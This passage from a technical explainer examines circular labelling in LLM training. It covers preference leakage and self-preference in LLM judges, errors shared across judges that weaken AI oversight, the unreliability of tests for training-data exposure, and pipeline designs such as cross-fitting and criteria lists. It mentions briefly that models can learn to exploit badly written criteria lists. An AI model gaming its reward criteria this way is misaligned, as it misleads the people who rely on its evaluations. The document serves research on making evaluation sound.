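In the second and third rows, a student wrote new answers and a fresh copy of Mistral trained on them. Most of the bias survived this step, even with different prompts, so the new model didn't need to train on the judge's own text to pick it up. In Li and colleagues' test, the writer had learned from the judge. Their definition also covers a judge that has learned from the writer, as in Shi and colleagues' pipeline, but they didn't test that direction.

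The results for relatives may understate the bias. The judges for the more distant relatives, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker than the models that wrote the answers. A weaker judge makes more random mistakes, which move win rates towards 50% and so lower the score.

The DPO test comes closest to reference-guided labelling. Li and colleagues first tuned Mistral on human-written answers. Mistral then wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one. They prompted the judge to solve the question itself first and compare both answers with its own, much like using a self-generated reference. The score was still only 5.2%, probably because a label only records a choice between two answers in the trained model's own style, whereas a tuning answer demonstrates the judge's style in every sentence. The score measures how much of the judge's preferences the model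 picked up from the labels, not how many labels were wrong.

Mixing in other data reduced leakage only gradually. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 answers, took between 10% and 70% from the judge, and filled the rest with answers written by humans or other models. The leakage score rose with the judge's share, and they found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

Smaller student models generally had higher leakage scores, but not always. The average fell from 26.8% for a 1B Llama 3 student to 23.4% for an 8B one, but among Qwen-2.5 students it peaked at 35.4% for the 3B model. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly superficial features that recur in the data, such as formatting. Memorisation usually increases with model size, so this is another sign that leakage works differently from memorisation.

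Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for programming and writing. One sentence in the paper says leakage is greater for objective questions, but this contradicts the paper's results and must be a slip. So the bias is largest on many of the tasks where a single reference is also a poor standard.

### Attempts to remove it

If judges respond to style, rewriting the answers should reduce the bias. Li and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For GPT and Gemini, the bias score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic features, to 9.8% when it removed formatting and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Rewriting also gives both answers some of Qwen's style, so these drops don't show precisely which features mattered.

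The researchers also tested corrections on pairs of answers that humans had labelled. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without correction, 18.3 when GPT-4 was asked to be impartial, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before its verdict. A single fixed adjustment to GPT-4's scores raised it to 20.7. Only an adjustment that varied with the kind of case, estimated from separate data, reduced it by a large amount, to 7.3.

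### Recognition or familiarity?

Judges may favour their own answers because they recognise them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own news summaries from those of two other models and of people with 73.5% accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Panickssery and colleagues say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

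Recognition doesn't explain preference leakage well. When Li and colleagues asked judges which of two answers came from their own student model, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time and Gemini 44.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama was right 29.8% of the time. A score so far below chance suggests that Llama could tell the answers apart but credited the wrong one to its student, though Li and colleagues count this as poor recognition too.

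Another possible cause is familiarity, meaning that judges favour text they would have been likely to write. Researchers measure this with perplexity. If an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has $n$ tokens (words or parts of words), its perplexity for a model is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If every token has probability one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

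Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested the effect of familiarity on six open models. Four favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written them.

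The evidence for familiarity therefore doesn't come from the judge with the largest self-preference. One of the four open models, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers, so a preference for familiar text doesn't always produce self-preference.

Later studies suggest that familiarity is only part of the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most familiar. Judges still had a self-preference ratio of 1.48 for code, but only 1.03 for health questions, where anything above 1 indicates self-preference. For code, the ratio rose to 1.88 on outputs that judges identified as their own, which suggests that recognition also plays a part. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), where judges compared answers in different languages, differences in perplexity correlated only weakly with their choices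 (around −0.3 to −0.4).

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports evidence, from tests on medical questions, against recognition as the cause of self-preference. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. If recognition caused this effect, telling the judges who had written each answer should have strengthened it, but doing so weakened it slightly. Familiarity remains the more plausible explanation for preference leakage, because it doesn't require a judge to identify its student.

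### Are the preferred answers simply better?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was correct. In pairs with only one correct answer, when the strongest models chose their own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct more than 95% of the time.

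The same models judged poorly on the problems they had got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Such cases are rarer for a strong model, but they are the source of reversed labels.

Even these mistakes don't prove self-preference. A judge that gets Benjamin's total wrong may choose its own $295 over another model's $280 because it can't do the sum, not because it wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, authorship made no difference.

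This control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in their reproductions of four earlier studies. In the retest of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference remained on other tasks. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, for instance, Gemma-2-9B chose its own inferior answers 22.9 points more often than other models'.

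These results weaken the general claim that judges favour their own answers, but they are less relevant to preference leakage. Li and colleagues' score already holds quality fixed, because both judges compare the same answers. The concern with references is that a judge favours a kind of text, whoever wrote it, and Roytburg and colleagues' control could hide a preference for a familiar style. If the other model learned from similar data, its answers would also be familiar to the judge, and subtracting its votes would remove that part of the bias.

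Li and colleagues' result isn't conclusive either. On an open question, GPT-4o and Gemini could have different but reasonable standards for a good answer, and each model's student would learn that model's standard. The leakage score would then be positive even though neither standard was wrong. Results also differ between newer judges. *LeMat-Synth* (2025) had four models extract data from scientific papers and then score the results. After correcting for human scores, only Gemini 3 Flash substantially favoured its own family, while DeepSeek-V3.2, if anything, scored its own work lower.

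### What this could mean for reference-guided labels

None of these experiments put a separate reference in the judge's prompt, so applying their results to reference-guided labelling is an inference. The results apply most directly to a judge trained on the references. Instruction tuning makes the tuning answers more probable and so lowers their perplexity. If judges favour low-perplexity text, a judge tuned on references may favour answers similar to them even when it isn't shown a reference.

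Shi and colleagues' "reference-free" judge had trained on DeepSeek-V3's references, so some of the improvement from its labels may have come from a learned preference for answers like DeepSeek-V3's.

The bias should matter less when both answers come from the same model. Suppose a judge prefers answer 1 when

$$(q_1-q_2)+b\,(f_1-f_2)>0$$

where $q$ is an answer's quality, $f$ is its familiarity to the judge and $b$ is the strength of the bias. Li and colleagues compared models tuned on different writers' answers, so familiarity could differ a lot. In Shi and colleagues' pipeline, the same tuned model writes all five answers to a prompt, so $f_1-f_2$ should usually be small and the bias should reverse fewer labels. It could still have an effect over 60,000 prompts if the judge regularly picks the answer most like DeepSeek-V3's. Preference pairs that combine answers from several models would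 be at greater risk.

Showing the judge the reference could weaken or strengthen the bias. A correct reference gives the judge facts to check answers against, so the judge has less need to rely on style. Krumdick and colleagues found that human references reduced self-preference. But if a model related to the judge wrote the reference, an answer in that model's style could benefit both from being familiar to the judge and from resembling the reference.

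### Judges from different makers share errors

Li and colleagues' low score for more distant relatives suggests that using a judge from another maker would reduce preference leakage, but models from different companies can still be similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 9 judges with 39 models and found that every judge tended to score models higher when their answers to test questions were more like its own. A judge can therefore be biased even when its own answers are excluded from the comparison.

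Judges from different makers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge the same material as two decision models, one of them Jev. The judges rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria, without reference answers. On the mistakes Jev was most confident about, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

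On criteria with several levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. Problems with the human labels may explain part of this pattern, as Rao and Callison-Burch accept, since raters can disagree or follow conventions that the criteria don't mention.

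Shared mistakes limit the benefit of adding a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch used a decision model's labels when its confidence was high and passed the remaining cases to another judge. Even with the best possible confidence thresholds, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Suppose two judges each mislabel 20% of preference pairs, and a developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of all pairs and right on 64%, so about 6% of the remaining labels would be wrong. In Shi and colleagues' tests, when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 55% of the time. At that rate, both judges would be wrong on 11% of pairs and right on 71%, so about 13% of the remaining labels would be wrong. The developer would still remove some bad labels, but far fewer than if the judges' mistakes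 were independent.

An unchecked reference from another maker is also less independent than it seems, because it can contain the same mistake as the trained model's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, and found more overlap between more accurate models.

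## How can circular labelling be detected and avoided?

A team that tuned its own model knows which references it used, so it only has to find out how the exposure affected the labels. A team that starts from someone else's model may have no such record and has to look for signs of exposure in the model. Both tasks are easier if the team sets some references aside before training.

### Comparing tuned prompts with reserved ones

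Before tuning, the team holds a random sample of prompts and their references out of training. After tuning, the model answers the held-out prompts and a random sample of the tuned ones. The judge labels the resulting pairs with the references in view, and people label the same pairs without seeing the references. The team then checks whether the judge agrees with people less often on the tuned prompts.

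If the judge is right on 80% of the reserved pairs but only 70% of the tuned ones, reusing the references has probably made the labels worse. With about 290 pairs in each group, the team has a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap this large. For the same chance of detecting a five-point gap, the team would need about 1,100 per group. But some of the gap may arise because the tuned pairs are harder to judge, since a model that has learned a reference tends to write similar answers to that prompt. If people also mark how much better one answer is, the team can compare pairs of similar difficulty.

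Equal accuracy in both groups is reassuring if the labels are only for teaching, but it doesn't show that a matching answer reflects ability. To test that, the team should compare how often the model's answers match the references in each group. In the earlier invented example, a developer couldn't tell from a match rate of 71.5% whether the model was using recall or skill. If the same model matches only 43% of the reserved references, the 28.5-point difference is probably due to recall, because any general skill gained from tuning should help with both groups. For questions like Benjamin's, the team can also change the prices and have a program calculate the new totals.

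*From Representation to Readout* (2026) gives some support for looking at answers in this way. After reinforcement learning with checkable answers, Qwen2-7B solved 17.0% of the mathematics questions it had trained on and 8.8% of similar unseen ones. Training moved the probabilities of the correct answers by almost the same amount in both groups, so tests based on probability showed little difference between them. The 8.2-point gap in solve rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9 points.

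Comparing the two groups of prompts can't reveal a fault they share. If whoever wrote the references always makes the same accounting mistake, the model can learn it from the tuned prompts and repeat it on the reserved ones, where its answers will again match the references.

### Removing or replacing the reference

The team can also relabel the same pairs without the reference and count how many verdicts change. If few do, either the reference added little or the judge had already learned its content. Comparing reserved prompts with tuned ones helps to separate these explanations. If removing the reference changes 20% of the verdicts on reserved prompts but only 8% on tuned ones, the judge has probably learned part of the references' content, which then still influences its labels on the tuned prompts when the references are removed. Running the untuned judge on the same pairs would provide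 a further check.

Replacing the reference with a wrong one, as Lee and colleagues did, shows whether the judge follows the reference it is given. But a judge should follow a verified reference, so changed verdicts show that the judge depends on the reference, not that the labelling is circular.

Replacing the reference with another correct one is more useful. For Benjamin's request for advice, the team could replace the reference that suggests sharing a novel with one that suggests borrowing the philosophy books. If the verdict between two good answers then flips, the label depended on which correct reference the judge was given.

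These tests examine the judge and can't detect recall by the trained model.

### Control answers

*GPBam*, the German law-exam benchmark, tested its judges with three control answers for each of its 81 cases: the case's own reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the case's facts. Three judge models graded each control, and the middle score counted. The case's own solution always scored 100, and the other two controls always scored 0.

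If the judges had given a high score to the solution to a different case, they would have been rewarding legal style, and a high score for the repeated facts would have meant they were rewarding overlap with the question. A team that labels pairs can use the same controls by pairing each one with an ordinary answer, which should nearly always win.

*GPBam* points out that these controls fix only the ends of the scale, and that they are easy because the judge can see the reference. Judges that pass them perfectly can still disagree about real answers. The three judges gave Claude Opus 5's essays average scores of 70, 74 and 90. Nor is a reference necessarily correct because a judge gives it full marks.

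Harder controls would reveal more about real labels. One example is the pair of answers to Benjamin's question, where A gives the right total in different words from the reference and B gives the wrong total in the reference's words. A team could produce many controls like B by having a program change one figure in a copy of each reference. This proposed test would show whether a judge rewards wording, but not whether the trained model has memorised anything.

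### Looking for exposure in the model

The simplest test for memorised references is to look for copied text. *GPBam* measured the longest run of words that each essay shared with its own reference solution. Because German legal essays share many stock phrases, it compared this with the longest run the essay shared with the solutions to four other cases. The median was 7 words for the essay's own solution and 5 for the others. The run was at least 20 words longer for the essay's own solution in only five of about 2,600 essays, and in those five the shared text was quoted from the question, statutes or a court decision.

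This test finds word-for-word copying but misses paraphrases and remembered conclusions. A model that had memorised Benjamin's total could still write Answer A.

Another test asks whether the model finds the reference more probable than paraphrases with the same meaning. Let $r$ be a reference with $n$ tokens, and let $r_1,\dots,r_J$ be paraphrases of it with $n_1,\dots,n_J$ tokens. The score is

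$$S(r)=\frac{1}{n}\log p(r\mid x)-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{n_j}\log p(r_j\mid x)$$

Even an unexposed model may assign a higher probability to a fluent reference than to a clumsy paraphrase, so the team should compare the tuned model's score with its score before tuning, if they have that version. For example, if tuning raises the typical probability of a token from 0.5 to 0.8 in the reference and from 0.5 to 0.6 in the paraphrases, the score rises from 0 to log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. This suggests that the model learned the wording and not just the content. If it learned only the content, the score may not change.

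A third test samples many answers to one prompt and checks whether they are unusually similar, which could mean the model is reciting a memorised answer. But the answers may also be similar because the question is easy for the model.

### How reliable are exposure tests?

Exposure tests work well after repeated training on a small dataset. Researchers usually report the tests' performance as AUC, which here is the chance that a random training example gets a higher exposure score than a random unseen one. In *From Representation to Readout*, a test based on the probability of the text had an AUC of 0.49 before tuning, 0.66 after one pass over the data and 0.91 after two.

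Detection tests work much less well as the dataset grows. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tuned an Olmo 3 base model on datasets of different sizes. When they tested the tuned model on its own, AUC fell from 0.80 with 10,000 examples to 0.50 (chance) with 100,000. When they compared it with its starting model, AUC was 0.82 at the smaller size and 0.73 at the larger. Shi and colleagues made two passes over 60,000 references, which falls between these sizes, so a team with a similar pipeline should probably compare the tuned model with its starting model.

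Zhang and colleagues also ran a full-scale pipeline of tuning on 2.15 million examples, then DPO and reinforcement learning. They held 250 examples per task out of each stage and tried to distinguish them from 250 the model had trained on. The best of 12 tests had an average AUC of only 0.529. Classifiers that used only the texts, not the model, did about as well when the researchers took the best of nine for each task. Data from the tuning stage was somewhat easier to detect, with an average AUC of 0.58 on the same test.

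Each stage of that experiment tested only the data from that stage, so it doesn't show whether tuning data remains detectable after DPO. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it tested finished OLMo 2 chat models for data from every stage of training. Averaged over the more effective of its 18 tests, AUC was 0.59 and 0.62 for two sets of tuning data, and 0.74 to 0.90 for three sets of textbook-style mathematics problems. In *WildTrace*, no test exceeded 0.54 on mathematics after tuning, so the higher AUC for mathematics may apply only to certain public datasets.

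The versions of the paraphrase and uniformity tests that these studies used did poorly. A test that compares a text with slightly altered copies averaged 0.51 in *WildTrace* and 0.59 in *OLMo-Detect*. The uniformity test in *OLMo-Detect* averaged 0.52, and 0.50 on data from the later stages of training.

Later training can also hide exposure without removing its effects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tuned models on benchmark questions with solutions from a stronger model. Several tests could detect this at first, but they became less reliable as reinforcement learning on clean data continued, while the models' benchmark scores stayed inflated. More instruction tuning on clean data didn't hide the exposure. The researchers attribute the loss of detectability to clipping, which some reinforcement learning methods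 use to limit how far one update can move the model. DPO's loss has no clipping, so the result may not apply to it.

False alarms are just as serious. Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of examples, neither of which the model had trained on. The sets came from different subjects, and a simple test separated them with an AUC of 0.91 by detecting that difference. In *OLMo-Detect*, choosing training examples without matching them to the unseen ones moved AUC by up to 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. A team that tests a public model therefore needs unseen references of the same kind as the suspected ones, which it can get by having the same writer answer new prompts from the same source.

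With a good comparison group, even a weak test can show whether a model was trained on a set of references as a whole. With 250 references in each group, chance typically moves AUC by about 0.026, so an AUC of 0.58 would be strong evidence that the model had trained on many of them, but nearly useless for deciding whether it had trained on any particular one. A near-chance result doesn't rule out exposure, because these tests often miss it.

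### What each design removes

Because detection is so unreliable, it is safer to design the pipeline to prevent the exposure. The table lists the main ways to do this or at least limit the damage. "Proposal" means that the design is supported here by reasoning rather than by an experiment on circular labels.

| Design | Exposure it removes | What remains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for tuning and labelling | Trained model and tuned judge | Style and habitual mistakes of the references' writer | Indirect tests of model performance |
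| Cross-fitting | Trained model and tuned judge, when labelling | The same, and the final model has seen every reference | Proposal |
| References from a second writer | Exact wording | Remembered conclusions and mistakes common to both writers | Proposal |
| Judge not tuned on the references | Judge | Trained model | Proposal |
| People check a sample of labels | None | Recall of correct answers | Proposal for this use |
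| Discarding near copies | Some word-for-word recall | Paraphrases and remembered conclusions | Indirect tests of prompt selection |
| Reducing the reference to criteria | Some of the reward for wording | Remembered conclusions and the reference's mistakes | Tested for accuracy, not circularity |
| Independent final evaluation | Final evaluation | Bad labels | Standard practice, with partial versions in earlier experiments |

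The most direct solution is to train the model on the references for some prompts and then have it answer others, so it can't have memorised the references the judge uses. *Tulu 3* reports an experiment on whether this reduces performance. Its developers ran DPO with 100,000 prompts from the tuning set and with unused prompts from the same public datasets. The unused prompts worked slightly better, and the best mixture contained both.

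*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with sonnets. On a measure of character overlap, DPO gained 0.19 points with the tuning sonnets and 0.28 with unseen ones, a difference far too small to support a conclusion. Both experiments measured the final model's performance, not the soundness of its labels. They give a team little reason to fear that separate prompts will harm the model, as long as the team has enough of them.

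Dividing prompts at random between tuning and labelling isn't quite enough if the set contains near-duplicates. If Benjamin's question appears twice with different names, one copy can end up in each group. *OLMo-Detect* dealt with a similar problem by comparing 13-grams, which are sequences of 13 consecutive tokens. It accepted a text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams appeared in the training data. A labelling team could use the same rule to keep near-duplicates in the same group, although it would miss a thoroughly reworded copy.

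### Cross-fitting 60,000 prompts

With separate prompts, each reference serves only one purpose. Cross-fitting, an idea from statistics, lets a team use every reference for both purposes without showing the judge a reference that the answering model has already trained on. With the 60,000 prompts in Shi and colleagues' pipeline, it could work like this:

1. Divide the prompts into halves A and B of 30,000 each, keeping near-duplicates together.
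2. Tune one copy of the starting model on the references for A and another on the references for B.
3. Have the copy tuned on A write five answers to each prompt in B, and the copy tuned on B do the same for A.
4. Have each copy judge its own answers, with the references for those prompts in view.
5. Tune a fresh copy of the starting model on all 60,000 references, then run DPO on all 60,000 pairs.

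Neither copy has trained on the references it judges with, so this removes both the answering model's and the judge's exposure to them in training. The final model trains on all the references, but only after the labels have been made, so its training can't affect them. Its match rate on these prompts would still be a circular measure of its ability.

The only extra work is one more round of tuning. Two passes over 60,000 references use 120,000 training examples, and the two half-sized runs together use another 120,000, for 240,000 in all. The number of new answers stays at 300,000 and the number of comparisons at 600,000. The references still cost $40.

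Using more parts would make the temporary models more like the final one, because each would train on a larger share of the references. But with $k$ parts, the additional tuning equals $k-1$ full rounds, so five parts would require four extra rounds.

The main drawback is that the pairs no longer come from the model that learns from them. Shi and colleagues had the model they were about to train write its own answers, because earlier studies had found that this worked better. A copy tuned on half the references may make different mistakes from the final model. The team could instead run DPO on each copy with its own pairs, but that would produce two models, each trained on only half the pairs.

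### Another writer, another judge or a human check

When references are synthetic, it is easy to have a second writer produce another set, but this removes only some of the model's exposure to the answers. If a model has learned from one reference that Benjamin's total is $280, it will match any other correct reference too. The second set helps mainly when the first is wrong or when the judge rewards similarity to the reference's wording.

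The team can also discard prompts on which the two writers disagree. Suppose each writer is wrong on 10% of questions. If the second is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases, about 3% of the remaining references are wrong. If their errors were independent, with the same chance that two wrong answers agree, the figure would be about 0.6%. Models share many errors, so the higher figure is probably more realistic. Voting over several references, by contrast, produces a label for every pair but leaves the doubtful prompts in the training data.

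A judge that hasn't trained on the references may be easy to find, because the starting model may be able to do the job. Using one removes the judge's exposure to the references, but the trained model is still exposed to them. The corrections for preference leakage are harder to apply, because the one that worked best needs separate data with human labels.

Human checks are the only item in the table that measures how many labels are wrong. If people find that 6% of 300 random labels are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. Mistakes in the references may be easier to find among pairs whose label changes when the judge works without the reference, so the team could check some of those too. It should keep the two samples separate, because the second can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Finding no wrong labels in either sample wouldn't rule out recall.

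Discarding near copies requires a rule for what counts as one. The team could adapt *GPBam*'s method and drop a pair if the preferred answer shares a much longer run of words with its own reference than with references to similar prompts. In the closest experiment, *BLEUBERI* selected the hardest prompts, but it kept or dropped whole prompts and wasn't meant to remove recall. A strict rule could throw out good answers, especially short ones such as sums, because there are few ways to write them correctly.

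### Turning references into criteria

One way to keep a judge from rewarding an answer for copying the reference's style is to turn the reference into a list of facts or criteria and give the judge only the list. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a language model to write the list. The model's instructions are to write weighted criteria in four categories (essential, important, optional and pitfalls), to avoid copying large blocks of the reference, and to treat the reference as an ideal answer that may not cover everything.

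*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn such a list into a score. If criterion $c_k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge scores answer $y$ on it as $s(c_k,x,y)$, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s(c_k,x,y)$$

Benjamin asked to get his bill down to $200. Suppose meeting that limit is a criterion with weight 5, and stating the new total correctly is one with weight 3. The answer that suggests borrowing the philosophy books brings the bill to $190 and earns 8. The answer that suggests buying two copies of the novel brings the bill to $220 and earns 3, although it looks much more like the reference.

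The result depends on which parts of the reference become criteria. If the model that writes the criteria adds "suggests sharing one copy of the novel" with weight 5, an answer that suggests this and meets the limit earns 13, while the library answer still earns 8, so the criteria are as narrow as the reference. The criteria can also repeat the reference's mistakes. And if a criterion for the original question is "gives a total of $280", a model that has memorized the total meets it as easily as one that adds up the bill.

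Criteria can make a judge more accurate. *GPBam* cites a legal question-answering study in which scoring answers against criteria taken from the gold answer correlated with experts' judgements at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for ordinary scoring of whole answers. This result doesn't show whether criteria reduce circularity. The survey also warns that models can learn to exploit a badly written list of criteria, and the experiments on self-preference found that judges with a list of criteria can still favour their own outputs.

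A team could combine criteria with cross-fitting to deal with remembered conclusions during labelling. The criteria would still come from the original writer, so any mistakes that writer made would remain.

### An evaluation with nothing in common

The final evaluation should use new prompts, new references if it needs any, and a judge that took no part in the labelling. Shi and colleagues met most of these conditions, but their GPT-4 judges may have favoured the DeepSeek-V3 style that the models had learned. For some tasks, a program can check the answers, so style does not affect the result.

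*GPBam* shows how an evaluation can limit these problems when a program can't do the marking. Its reference solutions come from a university's exam course, and its developers keep them private, which makes it less likely that models will train on them. The judges are three models from separate companies. Because all three also took the exam, the developers estimated how much each favoured its own essays. Correcting for this lowered the three models' scores by only 1.6 to 2.7 points and didn't change the ranking. But outsiders can't inspect the private cases, and results on 81 cases from one branch of German law are weak evidence about a general chatbot.

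To find out whether reusing references did harm, researchers need to compare models that differ only in whether the labelling references had already appeared in tuning. Shi and colleagues' experiment didn't include this comparison. Evaluating one model isn't enough, even if the evaluation is fully independent.

### With one set of references and no money for another

A team with 60,000 references and a small budget could proceed as follows:

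1. Group near-duplicate prompts. Before any training, set aside groups containing about 6,000 prompts.
2. Tune on half of the remaining prompts and label answers to the other half. If the budget covers a second round of tuning, use cross-fitting instead.
3. Use the starting model as the judge if it can follow the judging prompt reliably. Otherwise use the tuned model, which hasn't seen the references for the labelling half.
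4. Test the judge with references to other prompts and with copies of the right reference that have one figure changed. If it prefers either kind to sound answers, change the prompt or the judge before labelling.
5. Have people label 300 random pairs without the references, and look for mistakes that recur.
6. Measure match rates only on the reserved prompts, and judge the final model by a separate evaluation.

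If the team has already tuned a model on every reference, it can't use that model for the first two steps. The best remedy is to go back to the starting model and tune it again on half of the references, which is often cheaper than collecting new data. If that isn't possible, the team can still use an untuned judge, run the controls and check a sample by hand. For questions with calculable answers, it can also change the figures and check whether the model still answers correctly. The labels may then be good enough to train on, but not to measure ability.
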